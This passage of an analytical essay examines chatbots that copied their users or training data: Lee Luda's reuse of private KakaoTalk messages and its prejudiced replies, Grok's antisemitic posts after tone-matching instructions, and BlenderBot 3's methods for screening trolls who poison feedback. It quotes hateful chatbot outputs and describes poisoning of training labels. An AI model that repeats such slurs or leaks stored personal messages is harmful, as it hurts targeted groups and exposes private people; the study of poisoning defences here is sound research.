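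One safety advantage of this design is that engineers who find a harmful sentence can delete it from $\mathcal{C}$, and Luda can never send it again. A model that writes word by word allows no such simple deletion. The disadvantage is that Luda will send a stored sentence, word for word, to any stranger whose message happens to fit it. Every reply from a selecting chatbot is a copy, whereas a model that writes its own text only sometimes repeats a passage memorised from its training data. If a privacy filter missed one sentence in 100,000, Luda's database would still have contained 1,000 sentences that should not have been there.

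### Prejudice without trolls

When asked about lesbians, Luda answered "disgusting" and "creepy". Buaeri, in *AI 'Iruda' Service Temporarily Suspended*, also lists an insult about Black people, the word "disgusting" for subway seats reserved for pregnant women, and a reply that disabled people would have to die. Some users were certainly trying to provoke Luda, and some men steered it into sexual conversations. But users controlled only what they asked. According to the regulator, Luda's replies were already in a database of messages that women in their twenties had sent to people they knew.

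The person who wrote a message may not have meant what it came to mean in Luda's reply. Somebody who typed "disgusting" could have been talking about a meal, and the scoring model could have chosen the word as a reply to a question about lesbians. Other replies are harder to explain this way, such as one in a screenshot described by Yonhap, in which Luda said it "really hates" lesbians. Only someone with access to the database could tell how many of the offensive replies were prejudiced when first written and how many were innocent messages reused in the wrong context.

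Scatter Lab had looked for this kind of problem before the launch. Its chief executive, Kim Jong-youn, told Chae (2021), in *Lee Lu-da 2.0*, that about 2,000 people had tried Luda over roughly six months, and that the company had banned biased and violent keywords it found in their conversations. He conceded that this was insufficient, because 820,000 people eventually talked to Luda. Suppose one user in 5,000 would ask a question that draws out a particular offensive reply. A trial with 2,000 people would have a 67% chance of missing that reply, but about 164 of the 820,000 users would see it. Banning keywords also works badly when a word is offensive only in reply to certain questions, as with "disgusting", which is a perfectly good reply to a description of spoiled milk.

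Luda copied ordinary people, whom Scatter Lab had picked by age and sex to suit the persona, but they were writing privately to their partners. Couples joke, talk about sex and speak badly of other people in ways they would avoid with a stranger. The imitation objective is supposed to match what a person said in the same situation, and a chat between lovers is a different situation from a stranger's chat with a commercial product. More accurate copying would have brought more of the couples' habits into Luda's replies.

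Two Korean executives publicly disagreed about who was to blame. Lee Jae-woong, a former head of the ride-sharing company Socar, blamed Scatter Lab rather than the users who exploited the chatbot. Namgung Hoon, the head of Kakao Games, said Luda was not at fault for embodying a generation's prejudices, and worried that the government would respond with irrelevant regulation. Lee had the stronger case, because users could only extract sentences that Scatter Lab had stored.

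### Which personal details came out

Accounts of the leaks conflict. Kim, writing in the Korea Times, reported that Luda gave out app users' names, addresses and bank account numbers. Yonhap reported only that some people claimed to have seen names and banks. Scatter Lab said it had removed names, email addresses, all digits and all English text, which would have made it impossible to leak an account number, but admitted that its filter had missed some names, depending on the context. Kim Jong-youn later said that of about 20 controversial screenshots, 19 "were either manipulated or mosaics". Luda probably revealed names, but the evidence that it revealed account numbers is weak.

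The regulator's findings were harsher than the company's account. It found that Scatter Lab had made no effort to delete or encrypt names, phone numbers and addresses in the 9.4 billion training messages. According to a note in a Korean law journal, *Case Study of the AI Chatting Service's Violation of the PIPA* (Park, 2021), the regulator also faulted the company for failing to pseudonymise the response database. Pseudonymising means replacing the details that point to a particular person. Removing digits and English letters would not achieve this, because Korean names and neighbourhood names contain neither.

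Scatter Lab had also posted AI models and 1,431 KakaoTalk messages on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The messages contained 22 names without surnames and 34 place names, along with people's gender and whether they were friends or lovers. If names were equally common in the response database, it would have held about 1.5 million names. The sample may not be typical, and a first name seldom identifies anyone to a stranger, though a former partner might recognise the full message.

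Koo reports in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded* that the company maintained nothing could leak, because the database consisted of separate sentences with identifying details removed and the model stored only numerical values. Splitting up a conversation makes the participants harder to trace, but a single sentence can contain a name and a place. The second reason applies only to the model, and Luda took its replies from the database, which stored the sentences themselves.

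### Why consent to advice did not cover a chatbot

On 28 April 2021, the regulator found eight violations of the Personal Information Protection Act and ordered Scatter Lab to pay 103.3 million won, then about $92,900. According to Jo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*, the total combined a 55.5 million won surcharge with a 47.8 million won administrative fine. It was South Korea's first penalty against an AI company for indiscriminate use of personal information, and the experts the regulator consulted were divided.

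Scatter Lab's main defence was that users had agreed. The privacy policies of both apps mentioned "new service development", and the company treated logging in as acceptance. The Asia Business Daily reported that the company had insisted in January that "there is no legal issue", while apologising for not explaining the matter properly. The regulator rejected the defence because users could not tell from those words in the policies that their messages would go into Luda. According to Park, the regulator also doubted that users had agreed to any new service that might show their conversations to other people.

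A clearer policy would not have prevented several of the other violations. Jo reports that Scatter Lab had processed information about people's sex lives without separate consent and kept the data of people who had closed their accounts. It had also collected data from children under 14 without a parent's permission. Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021) puts the number of children at 48,000 for Text At, 120,000 for Science of Love and 39,000 for Luda itself.

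Kim Borami, a lawyer quoted by Yonhap, pointed out that Scatter Lab had no consent from the other person in each conversation. A man whose girlfriend submitted their chat may never have heard of Science of Love, so no wording in the app could have obtained his consent. Leaving out his messages would help only partly, since her messages were often about him.

Park thinks the decision puts companies in a difficult position. When they collect text, they don't yet know what they will build with it, and asking every user again later is difficult. They therefore ask for broad consent, which may be invalid because users can't foresee how their text will be used. As an alternative, Korean law allows companies to develop new services with pseudonymised data, but finding every personal detail in free-form text is very hard. Park suggests not punishing companies that miss some details without intent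 or gross negligence, and wants legislators to define fair uses of data.

His point about free-form text is convincing. The difficulty of asking again looks less serious, because Scatter Lab says it asked Science of Love's users for new consent after the scandal. Some would presumably refuse or never answer, leaving the company with less data, but that has to happen if consent is to limit copying.

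A change of owner raises a similar question. In October 2026, 40 US attorneys general intervened over who could buy the user chats of Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters. They wanted any buyer to honour the choices of users who had opted out, according to *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026).

### Deletion, and a lawsuit that needed the evidence

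On 15 January 2021, within days of suspending Luda, Scatter Lab announced that it would destroy the response database and the model once the official investigations ended. It would delete the original conversations from the two apps only for users who asked. By August the company said it had erased all the databases and conversations it had collected to develop Luda.

Deletion was more thorough than filtering, but it could not remove any copies already downloaded from GitHub, where the models had been public from October 2019 to January 2021. It could also destroy evidence. About 400 people sued Scatter Lab that January, and The Korea Herald's *AI chatbot mired in legal dispute over data collection* (2021) reports that they asked the Seoul Eastern District Court to order the company to preserve the database. Without it, a plaintiff would struggle to prove that Luda had used their messages.

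The court ruled for the plaintiffs on 12 June 2025. The law firm Hogan Lovells' summary, *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, says the court found that the company had failed to obtain clear, meaningful consent. Scatter Lab had argued that it had sufficiently pseudonymised the data, and that training Luda was scientific research and so exempt from the consent requirement. The court rejected both arguments and awarded each affected user between 100,000 and 400,000 won (roughly $73 to $290). Scatter Lab had appealed by mid-July (Lee, 2025, *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*), and Hogan Lovells lists the case as under appeal.

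The regulator's penalty was about 172 won, or 15 US cents, for each of the 600,000 app users. The smallest court award was nearly 600 times as much. If all of the roughly 400 original plaintiffs received an award, the total would be between 40 million and 160 million won, a range that includes the regulator's penalty. If every app user received the minimum, Scatter Lab would owe 60 billion won. The cost of using messages without consent therefore depends heavily on how many users sue.

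### Plans for a second Luda

Kim Jong-youn wanted to bring Luda back. He told Chae that users had written to the company after the suspension, including one whose birthday Luda had remembered when their parents had not. In August 2021 he said that for the next version, besides asking for new consent, Scatter Lab was removing identifying details more strictly than the government suggested, and outside experts were regularly evaluating the process. The company also planned to consult ethics experts and run another public trial.

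The largest change was that Luda would generate only sentences that were not in its database. After learning "I'm still doing this", for instance, it might generate "I'm working hard". This would stop Luda from sending somebody's exact words to a stranger, and a former partner would be less likely to recognise them. The new sentences could still contain names or insults.

To address the insults, Scatter Lab planned to have three people check whether data was discriminatory, using guidelines based on government advice and research on AI ethics. Checking each of the old database's 100 million sentences three times, at five seconds per check, would take one person about 208 years of full-time work. The company would need a much smaller database, or a program that learned from a sample of the checkers' decisions. Kim Jong-youn also acknowledged that a sentence such as "I don't like that person"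 can be harmless or discriminatory depending on the context. To catch the discriminatory uses, the checkers would have to read each reply with the message it answers, and the same sentence can answer many different messages.

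## Grok, July 2025: told to match the tone of users' posts

On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Adolf Hitler in public replies to users of X. Its maker, xAI, switched the replies off that afternoon and later blamed a set of retired instructions that had come back into use for about 16 hours. Grok needed no new training to copy its users, because the instructions were to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. By contrast, Microsoft had advertised Tay in 2016 as a chatbot that would learn from its conversations, and Scatter Lab had built its chatbot from old messages.

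### What Grok posted

X users call up Grok by typing "@grok" in a post, and its answer appears publicly in the same thread. Research cited in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) found that people mostly do this to get information, check facts or take part in debates.

The best-known exchange began when a troll account under the name Cindy Steinberg described children who died in a flood at a Christian summer camp in Texas as "future fascists". Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, recounts that Grok responded by linking surnames like Steinberg to "anti-white" activism and adding "every damn time", an antisemitic meme about Jewish surnames. When a user asked which twentieth-century figure could best deal with the problem, Grok chose Hitler. Asked why, it wrote approvingly of rounding people up and sending them to camps. It also called itself "MechaHitler".

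Many of the worst replies answered leading questions, but Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) notes that some contained Nazi references nobody had asked for. Grok also insulted Polish Prime Minister Donald Tusk in Polish and wrote replies in Turkish that prosecutors considered insults to President Erdoğan, the republic's founder Atatürk and religious values.

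Turkey was the first to react. On 9 July, a court in Ankara blocked some of Grok's posts for allegedly insulting Erdogan and religious values, and prosecutors opened an investigation. According to Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025), the authorities had identified about 50 posts, and such insults carry up to four years in prison. Critics say Turkey often uses this law to stifle dissent, so the court order is a poor measure of how much harm the posts did.

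Poland's digitisation minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, asked the European Commission to investigate Grok under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms (Tar (2025), in *X's Grok chatbot faces call from Poland for EU probe*). He also warned that Poland could ban X. In a later statement about hate speech on Grok, a Commission spokesperson called its output "appalling" and said the Commission was in touch with X (LexisNexis' *EU is in touch with X regarding hate speech content on Grok*).

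### The instructions xAI blamed

xAI published its explanation on 12 July, and a Dutch web page, *Groks instructies*, reproduces it at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated some code that feeds into the Grok bot on X. The update unexpectedly added a block of old instructions to what the model read before each reply. xAI said the fault had nothing to do with the underlying language model. Staff saw bad replies on the morning of 8 July and disabled the bot at 3:13 p.m., so it kept posting for at least three hours after they had noticed the problem.

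xAI looked for the cause with ablations, removing parts of the system to see whether its behaviour changed. The company blamed three lines of instructions, which Engadget and the independent AI researcher Simon Willison (2025) quote. The first told Grok to speak bluntly and not to worry about offending "people who are politically correct". The second was "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." The third began "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging", and included an instruction not to repeat information from the original post.

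xAI said these lines led Grok to ignore its "core values" in some cases to make a reply engaging, and to reinforce any leanings users had already shown, including hate speech in the same thread. The company singled out the instruction about tone, which it said made Grok prioritize fitting in with earlier posts over answering responsibly or refusing.

The third line combines two possible measures of a chatbot's success, matching what people say and keeping them engaged. Both are written as instructions instead of being built into training.

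### How a thread becomes the example

Posts in the same thread tend to resemble each other, so a model that predicts text well uses the style of the posts so far to work out what comes next. Suppose that 1% of the threads in the training text are hostile, and that an abusive post is ten times as likely to appear in a hostile thread as in an ordinary one. If each post counts as separate evidence, an ideal predictor that has read $n$ abusive posts puts the odds that the thread is hostile at

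$$\frac{P(\text{hostile}\mid n)}{P(\text{ordinary}\mid n)}=\frac{0.01}{0.99}\times 10^{\,n}$$

One abusive post raises the probability from 1% to 9%, a second raises it to 50% and a third to 91%. The predictor then predicts that the next post will be hostile too.

Developers train assistants to resist this tendency. Their example conversations include polite answers to rude messages, so the model learns to keep its own tone whatever the user writes. An instruction to reflect the tone of a post works against that training by directing the model to copy the tone of the thread.

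Matching the tone of users' posts counts as learning from users even though no weights change, just as following a request to reply in the style of a wizard does. A troll has far more influence over a thread than over a model's training data. In the invented example used for Tay, trolls supplied 17% of the messages, whereas a troll who starts a thread and calls Grok straight away supplies the whole thread. Limiting how many messages each user contributes would not help, and the developer has no chance to filter the posts before the model uses them.

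Grok's own replies also become part of the thread, so if it answers one abusive post with another, it has two abusive posts to match in its next reply. The progression from surnames to Hitler to camps fits this pattern, but users also asked leading questions.

### Meta's experiment with emojis

Meta saw similar copying while training chatbots for its social apps. In its reinforcement learning, the model received a fixed conversation history and wrote only the next reply, which a reward model scored. When such training produces too many emojis, developers usually suspect that the reward model has learned to favour them. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CharacterFlywheel* by removing every emoji from the reward model's input, so that emojis could not affect the score. The average emoji count still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps.

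Nie and colleagues attribute the rise to the conversation histories, which the chatbot could still read in full. They write that models of this kind "strongly mimic prior turn styles" and conclude that developers must also correct unwanted habits in the conversations used for training.

The experiment shows that the reward model was not rewarding emojis directly. It is less conclusive about whether the histories caused the increase, because the paper reports no comparison run with emojis removed from the histories as well. The reward model could still have preferred excited wording, and a chatbot that writes more excitedly will probably use more emojis. Copying from the histories also doesn't fully explain the increase. The model could already imitate them at the first step, so something in the next 120 steps must have strengthened the habit. Meta was changing the model's weights throughout,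 whereas xAI says weight changes played no part in Grok's case.

Meta's effort to reduce overused phrases such as "OMG" and "LOL" provides some further support. Engineers built a program that removed many of them from both the fine-tuning examples and the conversations used in reinforcement learning, and repetitive phrases in live chats fell by 60%. Because Meta cleaned both, the drop can't be attributed to cleaning the conversations alone.

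The experiment suggests that checking Grok's replies is not enough if the model keeps reading the material it copies. xAI's first announced remedy was such a check. On the evening of 8 July, Grok's account said the company had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X" (Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025)). This filter can stop an abusive reply from appearing, but the model remains just as likely to write one.

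### Was it the tone instruction or something else?

Many observers, including Willison, first blamed two other instructions, which xAI had added to Grok's published system prompt over the weekend before the incident. The first was to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. The second was not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as they were well substantiated.

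The timing gives this explanation some support. In June, Grok had called claims of "Jewish control" of the media antisemitic, as eWeek reports. On 5 July, it wrote that Jewish people "dominate leadership" in Hollywood studios and repeated critics' complaints about the effect on films (Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025)). The retired instructions cannot have caused that reply, because they only returned two days later. However, users had led Grok towards the subject. The Algemeiner's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Promoted Antisemitic Conspiracy Trope After New Upgrade* shows one asking whether "a particular group" ran Hollywood and put subversive themes into films.

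The New York Times later put 41 political questions to Grok under the different system prompts that xAI had used over time, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. In May, Grok had declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Under the "politically incorrect" prompt, it named the left. This is good evidence that the published instructions changed Grok's answers to political questions. But the test didn't place the questions in hostile threads, so it reveals little about how Grok behaved in them.

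xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line after the incident and restored it on 15 July, so the company evidently did not think that the line was enough to cause another outbreak. The two explanations also overlap, because one of the three lines xAI blamed was about offending people who are politically correct.

Another possibility is that the model was unusually easy to push toward extremist replies. Willison quotes Ian Bicking's objection that a small change to the system prompt can't turn other models into racists and Nazis. Axios points out that Musk's company had trained Grok on posts from X, where he had loosened the rules on extremist views. The Steinberg exchange somewhat supports this possibility. As Czopek describes it, the troll's post attacked dead children and did not mention Jews. Matching its tone could explain a cruel reply, but the antisemitism must have come from somewhere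 else, such as the model's training data or other posts it had read.

The Decoder reports that a business version of Grok without the special instructions answered the same political questions about as neutrally as ChatGPT or Gemini. xAI also said the incident affected none of its other services. But a model could well have absorbed antisemitic material from X and still write neutrally until an instruction or a hostile thread brought it out.

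Grok can also search for sources and add them to its input before it answers. *No Grok No*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the few sources Grok had found influenced one of its partisan replies more than its system prompt did. If the same thing happened on 8 July, Grok may also have been copying posts from outside the thread. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, thought the likely cause was a "soft launch" of a new version of Grok (Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*). xAI was about to release Grok 4, but its statement contradicts her, because it says the underlying model was not the cause.

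An exchange reported in Poland suggests that the retired instructions were in use. When a fact-checker questioned Grok about its insults, it replied that it told the truth without beating around the bush and that an update had made it more "based", slang for being unapologetic about one's opinions (PAP's *Polish deputy PM outraged by tweets published by Musk's AI model*). Three days after that report, xAI published the instructions, which told Grok to tell it like it is and described it as "maximally based". This is only modest support, because the word is common on X and chatbots' accounts of their own workings are unreliable.

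The public evidence isn't enough to tell how much each cause contributed. xAI announced the conclusions of its ablations but not the data, such as how often Grok produced hate speech with each line removed. Willison found that the first of the blamed lines had never appeared in the prompts xAI published, so outsiders could not have included it in their own tests. A better experiment would ask the same questions in hostile and neutral threads, with each instruction switched on and off. If the tone instruction was mainly responsible, removing it should reduce abuse in hostile threads and make little difference in neutral ones.

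The most plausible explanation is that several causes combined. Grok was already repeating an antisemitic trope before the faulty update, probably in part because of the published instructions, and the retired instructions then made its behavior much worse. Grok went from remarks about Hollywood to praise for Hitler soon after the retired instructions returned. This timing is imperfect evidence, because eWeek reports several other changes to the system prompt between Sunday and Tuesday.

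### What xAI changed

xAI deleted the retired instructions and restructured the software around the bot. It then simulated the posts and threads that had set off the abuse, to check that the problem had gone. This is a better test than asking isolated questions, which contain no hostile posts for the model to copy. The company also added monitoring and new checks before release.

xAI also promised to publish the bot's new system prompt, but it had made a similar promise two months earlier. In May, someone changed Grok's instructions without authorisation, and the bot began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about baseball and taxes. xAI said then that it would publish its system prompts and prevent employees from changing them without review. Neither measure exposed the July instructions before they went live. Willison recommended that xAI update the public copy automatically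 whenever it deploys a new prompt.

Deleting the faulty instructions had stopped Grok from copying hostile threads, but jokes about its earlier posts were still online. Soon after Grok 4 was released on 9 July, users asked for its surname. It had none, so it searched the internet, found the viral meme and sometimes answered "MechaHitler". xAI added an instruction not to trust outside sources about Grok's identity.

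## BlenderBot 3, 2022: learning from the public while screening out abusers

Microsoft had advertised Tay as a chatbot that learned from everyone who talked to it. In 2019, researchers at Stanford University and Facebook (now Meta) tried a more selective approach, in which the chatbot copied users when they seemed satisfied and asked them for advice when they didn't. In 2022, Meta released BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot meant to learn from the public. Its developers worked on ways to recognise trolls before their words and ratings entered the training data.

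### Copying satisfied users and asking the others

Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, call their system a self-feeding chatbot because it collects its own training examples. It made small talk by picking replies from 127,712 stored sentences, much as Lee Luda later did. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The developers train the chatbot on conversations between people. They also train a satisfaction model, which estimates how pleased the user is.
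2. During a chat, the satisfaction model reads each new message from the user and gives a score between 0 and 1.
3. If the score is above 0.5, the chatbot stores the user's message as an example of what to say at that point in a conversation, and carries on.
4. If the score is lower, the chatbot writes "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?" It stores the answer as advice and asks for a new topic.
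5. From time to time, the developers retrain the chatbot on everything it has stored.

With only 1,000 rated examples, the satisfaction model caught 84% of the chatbot's mistakes, and 84% of its warnings were correct. Hancock and colleagues also considered having the chatbot ask for advice whenever its confidence in a reply was low, but at the best setting about six in ten of those requests would have been unnecessary. Confidence can be low simply because a question has several good answers, so a user message such as "What are you talking about?" is a clearer sign of failure.

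About half the advice (53%) was sentences the chatbot could have used unchanged as replies. Much of the rest was instructions, such as "answer the question about having children!", which would make odd replies. The chatbot therefore learned to predict the advice a user would give, but not to say it. The two tasks shared the same weights, so training it to predict advice also improved its choice of replies.

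The researchers measured the gains by having the chatbot pick a person's real reply out of 20 candidates, which random guessing would get right 5% of the time. A chatbot trained on 20,000 examples of human conversation was right 30.3% of the time. Adding 60,000 copied replies and 60,000 pieces of advice raised this to 39.7%. With all 131,000 human examples, the same additions raised accuracy only from 44.7% to 46.3%. On average, 20,000 pieces of advice helped about as much as 60,000 copied replies, probably because each piece of advice dealt with a mistake the chatbot had just made.

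Accuracy depended on whose replies the chatbot copied. Including the replies of dissatisfied users lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for the chatbot with 20,000 human examples and by 0.6 points for the one with 131,000. Copying the chatbot's own replies lowered it much more. Even when the researchers kept only those that seemed to have satisfied the user, the smaller system's accuracy fell from 30.3% to 22.7%.

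The users in this experiment were crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, and the researchers had told them to chat naturally. Some gave careless answers, but they had little reason to attack the system. Satisfaction would be a poor filter against trolls, because a troll who gets a chatbot to insult somebody is satisfied. Under the rule, the chatbot would copy the troll's messages and ask the polite user who objected for advice.

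### What Meta released and what it collected

Meta's research division opened BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States on 5 August 2022 (Meta AI, 2022). The largest version had 175 billion weights, could search the internet and kept a memory of each user. Meta published the code and the smaller models, and offered the largest one to researchers on request. Users had to agree not to provoke offensive statements on purpose, but this was unlikely to deter trolls.

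Each reply came with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button. A user who pressed thumbs-down could say whether the reply was off topic, nonsensical or incorrect, rude or inappropriate, spam-like, or bad for another reason. The chatbot then apologised and sometimes asked what it could have done better. Users could untick a box to keep a conversation out of the research data.

In *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that learns continually, though the model would not change while people talked to it. Meta would gather conversations, filter out suspicious users, retrain the model in large batches and compare each new version with the last. The researchers warn that users might try to teach the model misinformation or abuse, and that the filters would miss some of this. They say nobody should deploy a retrained model before studying its safety.

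A separate safety model and a list of keywords checked the user's messages and the chatbot's planned replies. If either looked unsafe, the chatbot changed the subject.

Users rarely flagged replies as offensive. In a trial before the launch, they flagged about 15 of the largest model's 9,197 messages (0.16%) as rude or inappropriate. Soon after the launch, Meta AI reported that users had flagged fewer than 300 of 260,000 messages (0.11%) for this reason. Users flagged more of those messages as nonsensical (1.36%) or off topic (1%).

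These rates understate the problem because most people never press a button. Crowdworkers later read a sample of the chatbot's messages from the first three and a half months and judged 1.1% inappropriate, while users had flagged only 0.1% over the same period. The flags were also unreliable, since crowdworkers considered 46% of the replies that users had marked inappropriate to be good.

### Offensive remarks before any retraining

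Within three days of the launch, journalists were reporting that BlenderBot 3 had made false claims about the 2020 election and antisemitic remarks. It seemed unsure whether Joe Biden was president (Hearing, 2022, *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot*), and it told CNN that Donald Trump was still president (Thorbecke, 2022, *It didn’t take long for Meta’s new chatbot to say something offensive*). When Popular Science raised the subject of Jewish influence, the chatbot answered that Jews "certainly are" too influential.

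BlenderBot 3 had not yet learned anything from the public at the time of that exchange. Silicon UK's *Meta Gathers AI Data As Chatbot Calls Zuckerberg ‘Creepy’* pointed out that the model was static and that researchers planned to use the conversations only later. But Popular Science, which published the exchange in *Meta’s new chatbot is already parroting users’ prejudice and misinformation*, blamed the users in its headline. Bloomberg News' *Meta’s AI Chatbot Repeats Election and Anti-Semitic Conspiracies* (2022) likewise introduced chatbots as software that learns from the public and mentioned Tay.

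The researcher Gary Marcus suggested to CNN that the older training data was responsible, since Trump was president when people wrote most of it. Users could still draw out prejudice with leading questions, and the chatbot could find it by searching the web, so the headline may have been partly right about individual chats. But the headline wrongly suggested that one user's prejudice had already spread to others through training.

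Microsoft had taken Tay offline within a day, but Meta kept BlenderBot 3 running. Joelle Pineau, Meta's head of fundamental AI research, called the offensive replies painful to see and said public demonstrations were necessary to build robust systems. Meta had already collected 70,000 conversations. In *‘It is painful to see some of these offensive responses’*, Meyer (2022) thought this was acceptable for a research demonstration, but he was more worried that a trial limited to Americans would produce a parochial chatbot.

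### What Meta gained from the conversations

The conversations proved useful. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed 227,637 of them, held from August to November 2022. They classed a conversation as adversarial if an automatic filter had flagged more than 5% of its messages, a cut-off they admit is fairly arbitrary. About a quarter were adversarial by this measure.

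Crowdworkers judged 66% of users' messages good, compared with 83% of the chatbot's. In adversarial conversations, they judged only 45% of users' messages good. They also found 10.3% of users' messages inappropriate, about nine times the chatbot's rate, so a chatbot that copied its users would have become far more offensive. When the researchers trained a small version of the chatbot on all the users' messages, its quality score fell from 83.3% to 79.0%.

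The researchers had more success training the chatbot on its own past replies, sorted into good and bad. They used a reward model to sort them, so they could label every reply instead of only the few that users had rated. Training then made the good replies more likely. For each bad reply, it made the words less likely relative to other words the chatbot might have used. The researchers then had the improved chatbot write new replies and repeated the process. This method differs from the failed attempt to train the self-feeding chatbot to copy its own replies, because the reward model classified the replies themselves and the training also used the bad ones.

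After three rounds at full size, BlenderBot 3x gave replies that crowdworkers judged good 94.4% of the time, up from 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. Members of the public pressed thumbs-up on 3.47% of its replies, up from 2.12%, and thumbs-down on 1.40%, down from 1.63%. The crowdworkers' test used only conversations that seemed safe, so it is weak evidence of how BlenderBot 3x would handle trolls.

To find out which feedback had been most useful, Xu and colleagues trained reward models on different sets of ratings and tested how well each could tell good messages from bad:

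| Ratings used to train the reward model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 94,428 thumbs from users | 80.7% |
| The same, after removing suspicious users | 82.0% |
| 22,928 ratings from crowdworkers | 88.8% |
| Crowdworkers' ratings and the screened thumbs | 89.2% |

Screening added 1.3 points, while paying crowdworkers for a quarter as many ratings added 8.1 points. The comparison favours the crowdworkers somewhat, because other crowdworkers supplied the correct answers for the test. The users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were also better training material than the table suggests. A reward model trained on these ratings alone raised the small chatbot's quality score to 89.5%, close to the 90.4% it reached with the best reward model. However, the best reward model also computed both scores, so they are not an independent test.

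Better ratings did not make the chatbot safer. In the most hostile conversations, a safety model classified 59.8% of the small model's replies as safe after this training, down from 64.2% before. The researchers think the reward model was scoring too many other qualities at once, and that some of the replies it labelled good were unsafe.

The researchers then added an explicit rule to the training data by replacing each unsafe chatbot reply with an offer to change the subject. When every offer used the same sentence, almost all replies in hostile conversations became safe, but the chatbot used the sentence everywhere and its quality score dropped to 39.7%. They next varied the wording to mention the topic and trained the chatbot not to use these sentences in harmless conversations. This brought the quality score back to 90.4%, with 99.6% of replies safe. The rule succeeded where learning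 from approval had not, but the chatbot learned only to avoid trouble.

Xu and colleagues also noticed that the setting affected how people behaved. They saw far fewer adversarial conversations during the small trial before the launch. After the press reports, many users wanted to discuss divisive politics, Facebook and its chief executive. The difference may be smaller than they suggest, because crowdworkers judged 31% of users' messages bad in the trial, close to the 34% found later. Still, a developer can probably prevent some trolling through design. An earlier text game from the same research group scored players on how well they acted their characters, and most of them behaved. The group also found that giving BlenderBot a friendly face encouraged friendlier conversations.

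### Judging a message or judging a person

Even a few hostile users can do damage. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) later showed that a few users' votes can change a model's behaviour for everyone.

In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) looked for ways to keep such votes out. They studied a simple task in which users label messages as safe or unsafe and a model learns from the labels. To find suspicious labels, they split the data into parts, trained a checking model on all but one part, and compared its predictions with the users' labels in the part left out. They repeated this for each part.

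One option is to judge each message alone and delete every label that conflicts with the checking model's prediction, but that model makes mistakes too. Suppose it is right 80% of the time, helpers always label correctly and trolls give the wrong label 80% of the time. Helpers will then conflict with the prediction 20% of the time and trolls 68%, so deleting every conflicting label would discard a fifth of the helpers' labels and keep about a third of the trolls'.

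A user's whole record is more revealing than a single label. If each user labels ten messages, a helper will disagree with the checking model's prediction about twice and a troll about seven times. A rule that flags anyone with five or more disagreements would catch about 94% of the trolls and wrongly flag about 3% of the helpers, if the model's mistakes are independent.

Ju and colleagues tried three methods based on this idea. User removal deletes everything from a person whose labels conflict too often. Combined removal does the same to the worst offenders, then deletes the remaining conflicting labels one by one. The third method gives each label a trust score and deletes those that score too low:

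$$\text{trust}(x)=\alpha\,f(x)+(1-\alpha)\,\bar f_{\text{user}}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the probability that the checking model assigns to the label the user chose for message $x$, and $\bar f_{\text{user}}$ is the average of $f$ over the same user's other messages. $\alpha$ sets the weight of $f(x)$ relative to that average. The method can therefore keep a dubious label from a reliable user and reject a plausible one from a troll.

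The researchers compared the methods on SafetyMix, a test they built from real messages and simulated users. Each user labelled about ten messages, 200 in total. In the main version, half the users were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time, so about 40% of all labels were wrong. The table shows how often the final model misjudged new messages. Safe and unsafe messages counted equally, so guessing would give an error rate of 50%.

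| Method | Helpers only | 50% trolls |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training, no screening | 4% | 31% |
| Message removal | 5% | 19% |
| User removal | 6% | 23% |
| Trust score | 4% | 15% |
| Combined user and message removal | 5% | 12% |
| Deleting exactly the wrong labels | 4% | 8% |

The last row shows the best result deletion could achieve, because the researchers used the true answers to decide what to delete. That result stays above 4% with trolls present because deletion leaves less data. Combined removal closed most of the gap between 31% and 8%, and it worsened the result by only one percentage point when there were no trolls.

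User removal alone did worse than message removal, even though it uses more revealing evidence. Ju and colleagues explain that it is too severe. These trolls gave the right label a fifth of the time, so removing them also discarded good examples, which the model needed because it had only 200 messages. Combined removal can be more lenient when removing whole users because it checks their individual labels afterwards.

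All the user-level methods failed against what the researchers call gaslight trolls, who submit only subtly offensive messages, without obvious swear words, and label all of them safe. Standard training had an error rate of 21% against them. Combined removal raised it to 28%, and user removal to 38%. The data contained no correctly labelled examples of subtle abuse, so the checking model had no good way to learn to recognize it. Message removal mostly deleted correctly labelled messages, since only 29% of the labels it picked out were false.

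This failure matters because ordinary chat logs resemble the gaslight case. People do not label their own messages as abusive, so treating unlabelled messages as acceptable in effect marks them all safe. Ju and colleagues therefore used a safety model from earlier research, trained on other data, when they tried screening on 527 messages from real BlenderBot 3 users. Screening identified bad messages more accurately when it took the user's other messages into account than when it judged each one alone. The sample covered only 81 conversations, but Shuster and colleagues also found that people who sent one unsafe message were more likely than others to send another, a pattern that user-level screening depends on.

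### When trolls are the majority

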